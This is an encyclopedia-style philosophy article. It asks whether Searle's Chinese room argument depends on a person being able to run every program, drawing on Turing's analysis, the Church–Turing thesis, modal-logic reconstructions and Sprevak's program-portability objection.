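# Whether the Chinese room argument depends on computation being human-executable

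## The Chinese room and the person who runs the program

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) devised the Chinese room argument to show that running a computer program is not enough, by itself, for understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting alone in a room and working by hand through a program for answering questions in Chinese. The answers pass for a native speaker's, but the person has no idea what they mean. Searle argued that since running the program does not give this person any understanding of Chinese, it would not give a computer any either.

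According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, 27 researchers published comments alongside Searle's original article, and the best-known replies since then concern what, if anything, in the room might understand Chinese. A smaller debate concerns whether a person could run the program at all, which the story takes for granted. The story seems to support a conclusion about all programs only if every computation is human-executable, meaning that a person following explicit rules could carry it out given enough paper, time and patience. Philosophers disagree about whether that is true, and about how much of Searle's conclusion would fail if it were false.

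### The thought experiment

Searle's example was the work of Roger Schank, whose group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer that he didn't, although the story leaves this out. Schank's machines could give the same answer because the programmers had supplied them with general information about what happens in restaurants. Some enthusiasts took this to show that the machines understood the story.

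Searle proposed to test a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked the way the theory says all minds do. He therefore imagines himself in the machine's place, locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which he might not even be able to tell apart from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him how to match its symbols to the earlier ones and which shapes to hand back in response to which shapes. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes.

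Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the shapes he hands back "answers to the questions" and the English rule book "the program". After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle also describes a comparison case that retellings often omit. The same people give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those too. An outside reader would find both sets of answers equally good. But Searle understands the English story and knows that the man left his hamburger uneaten, whereas in Chinese he has only matched shapes to other shapes. He needs only this contrast for his argument. He grants that understanding comes in degrees (he understood French better than German) and that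 some cases may be unclear, but he takes his Chinese to be a clear case of not understanding.

The person in the room is usually known as the operator.

### Strong AI and the conclusion against it

Searle told the story to argue against a view he called strong AI, which holds that running the right program makes a computer literally understand, and that the program therefore explains how people understand. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind and testing hypotheses about it.

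Searle treats the two claims of strong AI differently. He bluntly rejects the claim that the computer understands. In the Chinese case he is the computer, and any other computer running the program has nothing that he lacks. He is more careful about the claim that the program explains human understanding. He thinks the story shows that a program is not sufficient for understanding, but he admits he has not ruled out that a person's grasp of English is just more symbol manipulation of the same sort, though he finds the idea incredible and sees no reason to believe it.

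The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a compact version of the argument against the first part:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

A "computing system" is any system that can run a program, so a person who can actually run the program counts as one.

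Searle's conclusion, which is narrower than its reputation, is that nothing could understand solely because it runs a program. He did not argue that machines can't think. He held that brains are machines, and that an artefact that duplicated what brains do to cause understanding would understand as well.

In another respect, Searle's conclusion is very broad. Schank's programs answered a few kinds of question about a few kinds of story, but Searle wrote that his argument did not depend on their details. He said it would also apply to two other well-known language programs of the period, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU and Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, and to "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena". His reason was that whatever formal principles the programmers put into the computer, "a human will be able to follow the formal principles without understanding anything". He did not separately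 defend the claim that a human would be able to follow them. In 1980 that claim hardly seemed to need a defence, because the theory of computation had begun with a person following rules.

### Why a person can stand in for a computer

In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person employed to do calculations by rote. Many thousands of them worked in business, government and research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to prove that no fixed procedure could decide, for every formula of a certain system of logic, whether the formula was provable in it. To do this, he needed an exact account of what a procedure is. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he developed one by starting with a person calculating with pencil and paper and removing everything inessential.

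Turing replaced the two-dimensional grid of a child's arithmetic book with a single strip of squares, which is enough for computation. The person doing the computation uses a finite stock of symbols, because with infinitely many, some would differ too little to tell apart. The person can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so the person has to compare them figure by figure. Each new look falls within a fixed distance of the last one, and each elementary step changes at most one symbol. The person's next step depends on the symbols in view and on what Turing calls the person's "state of mind", and only a finite number of these states matter.

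Turing found a way to describe a person's calculation without referring to his "state of mind", which sounds like what the Chinese room is about. The person can always stop, forget everything and resume later, provided he leaves himself a note of how to continue. If he does only one step at a sitting, the note and the strip of paper together completely determine the progress of the calculation. A different person could therefore do each step, and none of them would need to know what the calculation was for.

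The procedure that remains is simple enough for a machine to carry out. Such a machine, now called a Turing machine, has a tape divided into squares and a finite number of internal conditions, and it scans one square at a time. Its condition and the symbol in the scanned square determine whether it prints or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, or changes condition. Turing's first example has four conditions. In the first, the machine prints 0 and moves right; in the second, it moves right; in the third, it prints 1 and moves right; in the fourth, it moves right and returns to the first. It therefore prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a blank square after each.

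A table of this kind is a string of symbols, so someone can write it on a tape. Turing used this to design a universal machine, one machine that can read another machine's table from the start of its tape and compute whatever that other machine computes. Modern digital computers follow the same logical plan, with a program in memory and a fixed mechanism that reads it and carries it out. The universal machine's rules are fixed and finite, so a person in the Chinese room who has learned to follow them can run a new program from a new tape without learning a new skill.

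Electronic computers existed by 1950, and Turing (1950) explained them to philosophers in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by comparing them to a human clerk. The clerk has an unlimited supply of paper and a book of rules, and may not deviate from the rules in any detail. The machine's store corresponds to the paper and the rule book, its executive unit carries out the individual operations, and its control ensures that the instructions are followed in the right order. Turing calculated that a hundred sheets of paper, with fifty lines to a sheet and thirty digits to a line, have about as many possible states as three of the computers then running at Manchester. Searle's room, described thirty years later, is the same arrangement with Chinese characters on the paper.

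Turing had also written programs for people to run. During the war he wrote instructions in English for the human computers who worked on German ciphers, and they did not need to know what the instructions achieved. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* he described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out, and said that he had made one that played chess. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* dates the first game of Turochamp, the chess program he wrote with David Champernowne, to the same year. The operator of a paper chess machine need not know chess. The operator can write down a string such as "N–QB7" and slide it under the door without knowing what it means, while somebody outside moves a knight. This raises the question of whether the operator now knows how to play chess, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists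 the paper machine among the forerunners of Searle's argument.

### A program to run by hand

A person can run a program without knowing what its symbols mean. For example, someone could take a strip of paper marked ▲ ○ ▲ ▲, put a finger on the rightmost mark, and follow these rules.

1. If the finger is on ▲, change it to ○, move the finger one place left, and consult the rules again.
2. If the finger is on ○, change it to ▲ and stop.
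3. If the finger is on a blank, write ▲ there and stop.

The run takes three steps.

| Step | Finger on | Rule | Strip afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ▲ (rightmost) | 1 | ▲ ○ ▲ ○ |
| 2 | ▲ | 1 | ▲ ○ ○ ○ |
| 3 | ○ | 2 | ▲ ▲ ○ ○ |

Anyone who can tell a triangle from a circle can do this, and doing it again on the result gives ▲ ▲ ○ ▲. If ▲ is read as 1 and ○ as 0, the first run took 1011 to 1100, which is eleven to twelve in binary, and the second reached thirteen, so the program adds one. But if ▲ is read as 0 and ○ as 1, the first run took 0100 to 0011, which is four to three, so the same program subtracts one (as long as there is at least one ○ on the strip). Nothing the reader did with the pencil favoured either reading.

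A program that could hold a conversation in Chinese would be enormously longer than a simple one, but on Turing's analysis it would contain no new kind of step. A person with enough paper and time therefore seems able to run it by hand, however capable the program is.

### The Church–Turing thesis

The general claim behind all this is the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, who reached an equivalent result independently and by a different route. It concerns what logicians call an effective method. In the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a method is effective if it meets four conditions:

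- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
- It produces the result in a finite number of steps, if the person following it makes no mistakes.
- A human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with nothing but paper and pencil.
- It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any mathematical function whose values can be obtained by an effective method, meaning a fixed procedure that a person can follow without insight or ingenuity. Nobody can prove this as a theorem, because "insight" and "ingenuity" have no exact definition, and Turing thought that any argument for it would ultimately rest on intuition. The support for it is still very good, because Church's definitions looked nothing like Turing's but turned out to pick out the same functions.

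According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate. The Chinese room argument needs the converse, that a person can carry out any computation a machine can. For Turing machines this is easy to justify, since a Turing machine's table is itself a set of instructions that a person can work through without any ingenuity. But that justification is separate from the thesis and applies only to Turing machines. If some computing does not consist of working through such a table, the thesis does not guarantee that a person could do it. This gap matters whenever someone, including Searle, appeals to the thesis to support the Chinese room argument.

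### Replies that let the operator run the program

According to the systems reply, which Searle labelled as coming from Berkeley, Searle is right that the operator understands no Chinese, but the operator is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the files of Chinese symbols. Georges Rey described the person as just the system's central processor.

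Searle answered that the operator could memorise the rules and the files of symbols and do all the calculations in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This demands much more of the operator than the original story did. Turing justified his whole analysis by the fact that human memory is necessarily limited, which is why his human computer has paper. Searle's operator now has none, and the reasons for thinking that a person could run any program with unlimited paper don't make it plausible that a person could do so without paper. Searle can reply that he means "in principle", but that requires setting aside the limit on memory that Turing's analysis assumes.

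Some critics grant that Searle could memorise the program but deny that this helps his argument. David Cole and Ned Block both argued that the result would resemble a case of multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head and the first unaware of what the second understands. The virtual mind reply generalises this idea by suggesting that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the operator and the whole system, much as a computer running a video game creates characters whose abilities are not the computer's. Marvin Minsky, and Aaron Sloman with Monica Croucher, suggested versions of this reply when Searle's article first appeared. Cole later argued that if the room were asked in Chinese how tall it is, or what it had for breakfast, its answers would not be Searle's. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone else, and Searle's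 failure to understand them is no evidence about whether that person does.

All of these replies assume that the operator runs the program. They have to, since on these accounts the running program produces the understanding. They differ from Searle's argument on what follows once the program runs. Searle thought the systems reply was so implausible that he was embarrassed to answer it.

Step 2 of the argument already claims, before that quarrel arises, that Searle *could* run the program, whatever program it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mark Sprevak's 2007 work as objecting to the assumption that any system, such as a person in a room, can run any computer program. Logicians call a method "effective" only if a person could carry it out. *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods* therefore denies, in its title, that every computation is human-executable. If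 that denial is right, a believer in strong AI can accept everything Searle reports about his own ignorance of Chinese and still maintain that Searle could never have run the program that produces understanding.

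## What the premise says and where the argument uses it

Someone who denies that every computation is human-executable might mean that a computer can produce results no person could reach by following rules, or that it can run a program no person could run. Or they might mean that it can do something physical, at a certain speed and in contact with certain objects, that no person could do. Each denial rejects a different reading of the premise, and it matters to Searle's argument which reading is true.

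### Three readings of the premise

Two ways of sorting a row of numbered cards show the difference. In selection sort, the sorter looks through the whole row for the lowest card, moves it to the start of a new row, and then looks for the lowest of the remaining cards. In merge sort, the sorter splits the row in half and keeps halving the groups until each is a single card. The sorter then merges the groups in pairs by repeatedly comparing the front cards of two groups and taking the lower one.

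| | Selection sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 1 4 2 | 3 1 4 2 |
| On the way | 1, then 1 2, then 1 2 3 | 1 3 and 2 4 |
| End | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| Comparisons | 6 | 5 |

On the **function reading**, the premise is that a person could compute any function that a computer can. A function here is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so merge sort and selection sort compute the same function. A person who knows only merge sort can therefore produce the same outputs as a computer that runs selection sort.

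On the **program reading**, a person could run every program, not merely match its outputs. Someone who knows only merge sort has not run selection sort, even though both put the cards in the same order. They could easily learn it, but the program reading also covers programs that look nothing like a list of instructions for handling cards. The Church–Turing thesis is about which functions can be computed, so it does not settle whether a person could run every program. For this reason, Mark Sprevak, in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability* (2007), denies that the thesis entitles Searle to assume that the room can run any program.

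On the **process reading**, a person could carry out every physical process that counts as computing, including its timing and its contact with the world. Suppose a machine in a postal depot runs merge sort on trays of letters. It reads the postcodes with a camera and has to finish each tray in two seconds, before the next one arrives. A clerk with a list of the postcodes could run the same program by working through every step of merge sort on paper, but would not have done what the machine does, because the next tray would arrive before the clerk finished.

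The process reading is the strongest of the three because it implies the other two. Any program that runs does so as some physical process, so a person who could carry out every such process could run every program, and could therefore compute whatever programs compute. The reverse does not hold, since a person might be able to match a program's outputs without being able to run it, or run it on paper but not in two seconds.

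Each reading can also be a claim about what people could do in principle, with as much paper, time and patience as they need, or about what they could do in practice. People may be unable to run a program in practice but still able to get its results by running a different one. To sort a million cards, merge sort takes at most about 19 million comparisons. At one a second, without breaks and ignoring the time it takes to move the cards, that is about seven months. Selection sort takes almost 500 billion comparisons, or nearly 16,000 years. A determined person could therefore compute the sorting function in practice by running merge sort but could not run selection sort, although in principle they could run either.

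"In principle" is harder to apply to the process reading. The usual idealisation gives the person more time, but a clerk who has only two seconds would have to work faster. Turing's analysis does not support that second idealisation, because he started from what an ordinary person can take in and do at each step and let the number of steps grow.

Searle relied on the program reading. In 1980 he wrote that it was "not the point at all" that machines can have the same inputs and outputs while working on different formal principles. His claim was about the principles themselves, and he made it without restriction. Speaking as the person in the room, he wrote, "I can have any formal program you like, but I still understand nothing". He had good reason to make the claim about programs, because a believer in strong AI may think that the steps matter, and that only one of two programs with the same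 answers produces understanding. Showing that a person could give the same answers by some other route would be no objection to that view.

### Some program, every system

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's short version of the argument, the words "there is a program" and "any computing system" do most of the work. If P stands for a program for conversing in Chinese and x for a computing system, strong AI is the claim that

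∃P ∀x (if x runs P, then x thereby understands Chinese).

Here ∃P means "there is at least one program P such that", and ∀x means "for every system x". Denying a claim of this form swaps the two quantifiers, so the denial of strong AI is

∀P ∃x (x runs P, and x does not thereby understand Chinese).

The premise is that for every program, there is some system that runs it without understanding Chinese as a result. The critic has to address every program because the believer in strong AI needs only one that works and does not have to say which.

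Suppose someone claimed that there is a sorting program that teaches whatever runs it what numbers are. A sceptic could give a person cards with unfamiliar marks and a list of which mark goes before which, and ask the person to run selection sort. The person would end up with the cards in order and no idea that the marks were numerals. This would rule out selection sort, but the claimant could answer that they had merge sort in mind. The sceptic would then need someone to run merge sort, because repeating the test with selection sort wouldn't show whether merge sort teaches its runner what numbers are, even though both programs leave the cards in the same order.

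The Chinese case works the same way. When Searle says that he could run the program, "the program" is not one that anyone has written. It is whichever program the believer in strong AI turns out to mean, so the claim has to hold for every candidate. Each time, the operator is the system that runs the program without understanding. If there is one candidate that he cannot run, the argument has not supplied such a system for that candidate and has not refuted the claim that it produces understanding. (It does not follow that the candidate does produce understanding. It might fail for other reasons.)

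In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, Robert Damper (2004) made a common complaint about the story, that Searle leaves out everything about the program, including how it works inside, how it uses knowledge of the world, and how it would answer if asked what the question before last was. He considered this a case of "undersupposing", Roy Sorensen's name for a thought experiment so vague that readers fill in different details and then argue past one another. Damper is right that the details are missing, but Searle could not have supplied them without weakening his argument. A full description of one program would have made the story an argument against that program alone. Leaving the program unspecified lets Searle cover all programs at once, but only if a person could run any of them, so he has to rely on that premise.

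Searle could use a weaker premise against a cruder version of strong AI. Some philosophers describe strong AI as the view that any program whose conversation passes for a native speaker's understands the language. Because this is a claim about every such program, a single program and a single operator would be enough to refute it. The function reading of the premise would then be enough, since if a person could produce the right outputs by following some program, that program could serve as the counterexample. But a believer in strong AI could give up this view and still hold that some particular program produces understanding.

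### The system need not be a person

To deny strong AI, Searle needs only to show that for each program, some system could run it without understanding, even if that system differs from program to program. He makes the stronger claim that the same system, the person in the room, could run any program without understanding.

These systems also don't logically have to be people, since anything that can run a program counts as a computing system. Searle accepted this in his 1990 *Scientific American* article (excerpted for an MIT course), where he wrote that programs can be implemented in any substance that can carry them. If no person could run some program, a machine made of water pipes could take the operator's place, as long as there were grounds for saying that it did not understand. Those grounds are easy to find with a person, because we can ask. So a critic who shows that no person could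 run a certain program removes Searle's evidence about that program, but doesn't show that whatever runs it must understand.

### The possibility of running the program by hand

Nobody has ever acted as the operator in the Chinese room. If no system ever runs a program, the claim that every system running it understands Chinese is trivially true, just like the claim that every coin in an empty pocket is gold. Strong AI must therefore be a claim about what would happen if something ran the program, and the operator must be a possible counterexample. Several philosophers have restated the argument in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, to make this explicit.

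Damper did this in 2006, using a pattern that Sorensen had devised for thought experiments that aim to refute a theory. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, set out his version as five statements that are supposed to be jointly inconsistent. In plain words they are roughly these:

1. Strong AI is true.
2. If strong AI is true, then necessarily, running the Chinese program brings understanding of Chinese.
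3. If running the program brought understanding, and Searle ran it by hand and passed for a native speaker, Searle would understand Chinese.
4. It is not possible that Searle understands Chinese.
5. It is possible that Searle runs the program by hand and passes for a native speaker.

Statement 4 is false as it stands, because Searle could have taken lessons. It has to mean that he could not come to understand Chinese just by following the program. The contradiction then seems to follow quickly. Statements 1 and 2 imply that running the program necessarily brings understanding. According to statement 5, Searle could run it. By statement 3, he would then understand Chinese, which contradicts statement 4.

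The replies differ in which of the five statements they give up. Searle gives up statement 1. Someone who accepts the systems reply can give up statement 3, since they think the system would understand and Searle would not. Someone who thinks no person could run the program gives up statement 5 and can keep the other four. The argument uses the premise of human-executability only to support statement 5, whatever program the defender of strong AI chooses.

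Mulder and Muller found a gap in this reconstruction. Statement 3 is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something were the case. On the standard account by the philosopher David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in every possible world that is similar enough to ours and where its first part holds. It is also true, vacuously, if its first part holds in none of the worlds similar enough to ours. Suppose Searle runs the program only in worlds less similar than that. Statement 5 is then true, because those worlds are still possible. Statement 3 is vacuously true, so it does not follow that Searle understands Chinese in any world where he runs the program, and all five statements can be true together.

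The repair is to add the premise that if A is possible, and B would be true if A were, then B is possible too. Mulder and Muller proved that the statements are inconsistent once this premise is added. They find it plausible and say they cannot imagine anyone defending its rejection, though they hesitate to treat this as proof. Still, because the argument needs this premise, practical limits can bear on its logic. If a person could run a conversational program only in a world where people live for millions of years and never lose their place, a critic might say that nothing useful follows from what such a person would understand. The critic would then have to explain why that world is too remote to count, since philosophers regularly reason about stranger ones.

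Mulder and Muller also discuss a shorter pattern, from Sören Häggqvist, that avoids the awkward fourth statement. Applied to the room, it would go as follows. It is possible for Searle to run the program. If strong AI is true, he would understand Chinese if he ran it. But if he ran it, he would not understand Chinese. So strong AI is false. This pattern needs a similar repair for vacuous counterfactuals, and it still assumes that Searle could run the program.

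### An objection that grants the premise

Other critics have no quarrel with the possibility of running the program by hand. Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, breaks Searle's story into six facts, from the occupant's ignorance of Chinese to the fluency of the answers. He treats all six as stipulations, in the way that a listener accepts the setting of a paradox. He then attributes two further premises to Searle. One is that the six facts are jointly possible, and the other is that if they are jointly possible, "syntax is not sufficient for mental content". (Syntax here is the handling of symbols by their shapes, and mental content is what a thought or a sentence means to someone.)

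Shaffer attacks the second of these. He thinks the story shows at most that this occupant lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. To reach a conclusion about syntax in general, Searle needs to assume that if this occupant does not understand, then syntax is not sufficient. Shaffer finds no argument for this in Searle, who elsewhere calls it a logical truth that syntax is not sufficient for meaning. Shaffer says it would beg the question to assume that claim here.

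His counterexample is a possible world, w1, that is exactly like ours except that its laws of nature permit one more emergent property. An emergent property is one that a whole has because of how its parts are organised, such as the liquidity of water. In w1, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. The occupant of a Chinese room in w1 could know no Chinese, just as Searle describes, because her rules are not rich enough, though she would understand it if they were. Her failure would therefore not show that all rules fail.

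Shaffer's dispute with Searle is therefore not about whether a human can execute the program. He mentions one way to deny that the six facts are jointly possible, which is to say that the occupant would understand Chinese, but he does not consider whether the rules might be too demanding for a person to follow. In w1 a person can follow the poor rules, and in his description of the richer case she follows the rich ones too.

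His occupant's two sets of rules resemble the two ways of sorting cards. Both could produce the same answers in Chinese, but only one would be rich enough for meaning to emerge. This is a version of the quantifier problem, since a failure with one program does not count against another. Searle could appeal to the premise that a person can run any program, and say that a person running the rich one still wouldn't understand Chinese. But the premise shows only that a person could run the program. A believer in emergence can accept that and expect the person to understand Chinese as a result. Even if every program is human-executable, the claim that the operator would understand nothing after running any of them requires a separate judgement, and Searle's readers have made that judgement about an unspecified program whose workings they can only guess at.

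### Not always, or never

Donald Nute's *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids* (2011) defends the Chinese room argument against this objection. Nute argues that Shaffer misread the modal scope of a major premise, which is how many possible worlds the premise is about. Shuyi Feng's *On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument* (2020) explains the dispute as one between "never" and "not always". Shaffer takes Searle to be committed to the claim that there is no possible world where the story's conditions hold and the occupant understands Chinese. On Nute's reading, Searle needs only one possible world where the conditions hold and the occupant does not understand Chinese.

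Feng thinks Nute is right about this. "One thing is sufficient for another" means that, necessarily, if the first is present, so is the second. A single possible exception makes such a claim false, even if things go differently in w1.

But Feng does not think that this settles whether the argument is sound. A premise can be false even if a critic has misread it, and Nute gives no further reason to think this one true. Feng therefore looks for a better argument on Shaffer's behalf. Suppose that in w1 it is a necessary truth that rich enough syntax is sufficient for meaning. In S5, a widely used system of modal logic, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. That is, if a claim is true in all possible worlds from the standpoint of one world, it is true in all possible worlds from the standpoint of every other. Rich enough syntax would then be sufficient for meaning everywhere, including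 in Searle's room, and his exception would be impossible.

The dispute then depends on whether w1 is possible. Shaffer asks readers to consider it and says it contains no contradiction. Feng answers with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. People can suppose that it is true or that it is false, and nobody has found a contradiction in either supposition. Yet one of them is impossible, because a mathematical claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false. In S5, the same holds for any claim that something is necessary. If Shaffer treats possibility as freedom from contradiction, as Feng argues he does, he cannot show that syntax is possibly sufficient without showing that it is sufficient. If he could show that, he would not need w1. Feng concludes that neither Shaffer nor Nute has justified a modal claim strong enough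 to decide the matter, and finds the same pattern in arguments about whether consciousness is physical and whether a perfect being exists.

But Feng's version of w1 is stronger than the one Shaffer described. Shaffer's emergent property depends on the laws of nature in w1, and S5 does not carry laws of nature from one world to another. Water might freeze at a different temperature under different laws, but that would change nothing about our water. If meaning emerges from syntax in w1 only because of that world's laws, w1 is compatible with Searle's exception, and Nute's defence succeeds against it.

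The defence also proves less than Searle wanted. If syntax is "not always" enough for meaning, there may still be some program that always is, and strong AI requires only one. Searle wrote in 1980 that running a program "is never by itself a sufficient condition" of intentionality, the way mental states are about things. By "never" he means that, for every program, there is a possible case in which it runs without producing intentionality. One occupant with one rule book provides such a case for only one program. Extending the claim to all programs brings back the premise that a person could run each of them.

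### How possible the operator has to be

Whether a case counts as a possible exception depends on what sort of claim strong AI is. Damper reports that John Preston, who introduced a 2002 collection of essays on the argument, thought that objecting to the story as unrealistic misunderstood it. According to Preston, it is irrelevant in principle that the operator would have to work at unimaginable speed or might be unable to memorise the program. Sorensen similarly holds that being far-fetched does not weaken a thought experiment, and that an objector has to show the right kind of impossibility. Damper finds the phrase cryptic but takes it to mean logical impossibility, rather than physical or practical impossibility.

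This is fair if strong AI is a claim about all possible worlds. An operator who runs the program without understanding in any possible world would then refute it, and the premise would need to be true only in a very broad sense of "in principle". But strong AI could also be a claim about what happens under the actual laws of nature. Shaffer remarks in a footnote that w1 may be the actual world. Someone who thought so would say that the right program produces understanding under our laws. To refute them, Searle would need an operator who is possible under those laws, not one who, under different laws, thinks a million times faster than any human being.

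Searle could object that this is no longer strong AI, because the understanding would come from the program together with a law of nature, not from the program alone. But he also relies on the laws of nature when he assumes as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. He does not claim that they would be sufficient under any laws whatever. A believer in strong AI can reasonably ask why programs should have to meet a higher standard than brains. If programs are held to the same standard, a merely conceivable operator no longer counts against them, and whether a human being could run the program becomes a question of fact.

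## Whether a person can run every program, or only compute what it computes

Mark Sprevak agrees with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese, whether the operator, the whole system or some further mind. But in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability* he argues that the room cannot run every program, and that Searle was wrong to think the Church–Turing thesis showed that it could.

Filipović (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, calls this criticism atypical, and it does fit awkwardly among the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts critics by how much they concede to Searle. Some think something other than the operator understands Chinese. Others think nothing in the room understands Chinese, but that a different arrangement, such as a computer in a robot's body, could. A third group does not concede even the narrow argument against strong AI. The encyclopedia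 puts Sprevak in the third group, although he grants Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese, which the first group denies.

Sprevak concludes that someone can accept Searle's argument and still hold that understanding consists in running a program. If P is the program that produces understanding, and the room can run only another program, Q, that gives the same answers, then the operator's failure to understand is no evidence about P.

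A believer in strong AI who adopts this defence has to stop treating fluent conversation as proof of understanding, as many already have, since Q converses as well as P does. Georges Rey complained in 2002 that Searle had confused functionalism with behaviourism. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, so they care how a system produces its behaviour, whereas behaviourists consider only what goes in and what comes out.

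### What Searle took from the thesis

In 1980 Searle simply asserted that a person could follow whatever formal principles the programmers chose. He connected the Church–Turing thesis with programs more explicitly in "The Critique of Cognitive Reason", a chapter of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). There he describes why people think of the brain as a digital computer, a view he goes on to attack. He starts from two results that he does not dispute: some Turing machine can implement any given algorithm (his version of the Church–Turing thesis), and a universal Turing machine can simulate any Turing machine. Together, he says, they imply that a universal machine can implement any algorithm. A person with enough paper can do whatever a universal machine does, so the operator in the Chinese room could also implement any algorithm.

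The first result is stronger than the thesis, which guarantees only that some Turing machine gives the same outputs as the algorithm, perhaps by quite different steps.

The inference also moves from "simulate" to "implement". A universal machine simulates the machine whose table it reads, but whether it also runs that machine's program is a further question. Searle in particular should address it, because he has always insisted that a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything.

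Sprevak therefore has a good case that the thesis does not justify Searle's assumption, but the assumption could still be true for another reason. To show that it is false, he needs a program that the room cannot run. The obvious objection is that the operator could always imitate the machine the program was written for.

### A program on the wrong machine

Programmers call a program portable if it will run on machines other than the one it was written for. Many programs are not portable in their finished form. A program in machine code is a list of one processor's basic operations, which the processor performs in a single step each. A processor with different basic operations cannot run the list as it stands. Someone has to translate it or write an emulator, a second program that reads the list and imitates the original processor's response to each item.

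A small example shows what happens in emulation. An adding machine has two jars of beads, A and B, and one of its basic operations adds as many beads to B as there are in A, leaving A as it was. The following program triples a number:

1. Add A to B.
2. Add A to B.
3. Add A to B, then stop.

If A starts with four beads and B starts empty, B holds twelve after three steps.

A clerk wants to use this program but can only put one bead in a jar, take one bead out, and check whether a jar is empty. He has no operation for adding one jar to another, so he borrows a third jar, C, and writes a routine. As long as A has beads, he takes one out and puts one in B and one in C. When A is empty, he restores it by moving the beads from C to A one at a time. Then he reads the next line of the program.

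| Stage | Adding machine (A, B) | Clerk (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| During the first addition | no such stage | 2, 2, 2 (among others) |
| After the first addition | 4, 4 | 4, 4, 0 |
| After the second | 4, 8 | 4, 8, 0 |
| After the third | 4, 12 | 4, 12, 0 |

Each addition takes him twenty bead movements and ten checks, so he performs ninety operations where the machine performs three. He also passes through arrangements that never occur in the machine, such as two beads in each jar. But whenever he finishes a line of the program, jars A and B hold what they would hold in the machine.

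The clerk could have tripled the number in fewer steps by putting three beads in B for every bead he took out of A. He would finish after sixteen movements and five checks. This gives the right answer without following the program in any sense, since he never adds A to B, and B never holds four beads while A also holds four. So he can match the adding machine's output either by merely computing the same function or by going through the machine's program line by line, with extra work inside each line.

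A person in Searle's room often cannot run a program as written but can still compute what it computes. On Turing's analysis, a human computer changes at most one symbol in each elementary step. If a machine had a basic operation that replaced a whole page of symbols at once, a person could not perform that operation in one step, but could replace the symbols one at a time before going on to the next instruction.

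In Searle's story, the programmers write for a human reader, which makes it easy to miss the difference between running a program and computing what it computes. An English rule book is a program for a machine whose basic operations are things an English speaker can do. Nobody doubts that a person can run programs of that kind, but there is doubt about programs for other machines, which the person in the room can work through only in translation or by emulating those machines.

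### Whether an emulator runs the program

If the clerk with the jars has run the tripling program, Searle can recover most of what he wanted. Suppose a machine has a finite list of basic operations, each of which turns one arrangement of symbols into another in a way that a person could work out by rule. A person who has a written routine for each operation can go through any program for that machine line by line, so if emulating a program is a way of running it, the person can run every program for that machine. The Church–Turing thesis helps here with each basic operation, though not with the program as a whole, because a basic operation only has to produce the right result for the next line to start correctly.

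If a person can compute whatever a program computes, and emulating a program counts as running it, then a person could run every program. The exceptions would be programs for machines with a basic operation that no one could replace with a routine on paper, such as reading a sensor or a clock.

Ordinary speech supports Searle here. People who play a thirty-year-old console game on a laptop through an emulator say the laptop is running the game, and they would be puzzled to hear that it was only simulating a machine that runs it. The universal machine, from which modern computers descend, also works by reading descriptions of other machines. But people speak this way because they want to play the game, and any process that produces the right pictures in response to the right buttons lets them do that. Someone who wants to know whether a program produces understanding may have reason to distinguish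 between running and simulating.

On the other answer, the clerk has run only his own program of bead-by-bead routines, and has used it to simulate an adding machine. The operator, similarly, runs an emulator. He does so without understanding Chinese, but this doesn't settle whether a machine that runs P directly would understand it.

In a 2002 essay that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Jack Copeland accused Searle of inferring that a system lacks a property because a simulation of it lacks that property. Searle is right that a simulation need not share the properties of what it simulates, so the original may have a property that the simulation lacks. A simulated storm is not wet, for example, but that does not show that real storms are dry. Copeland's example was an operator who simulates a neural network, but the point applies to any machine that the operator only simulates.

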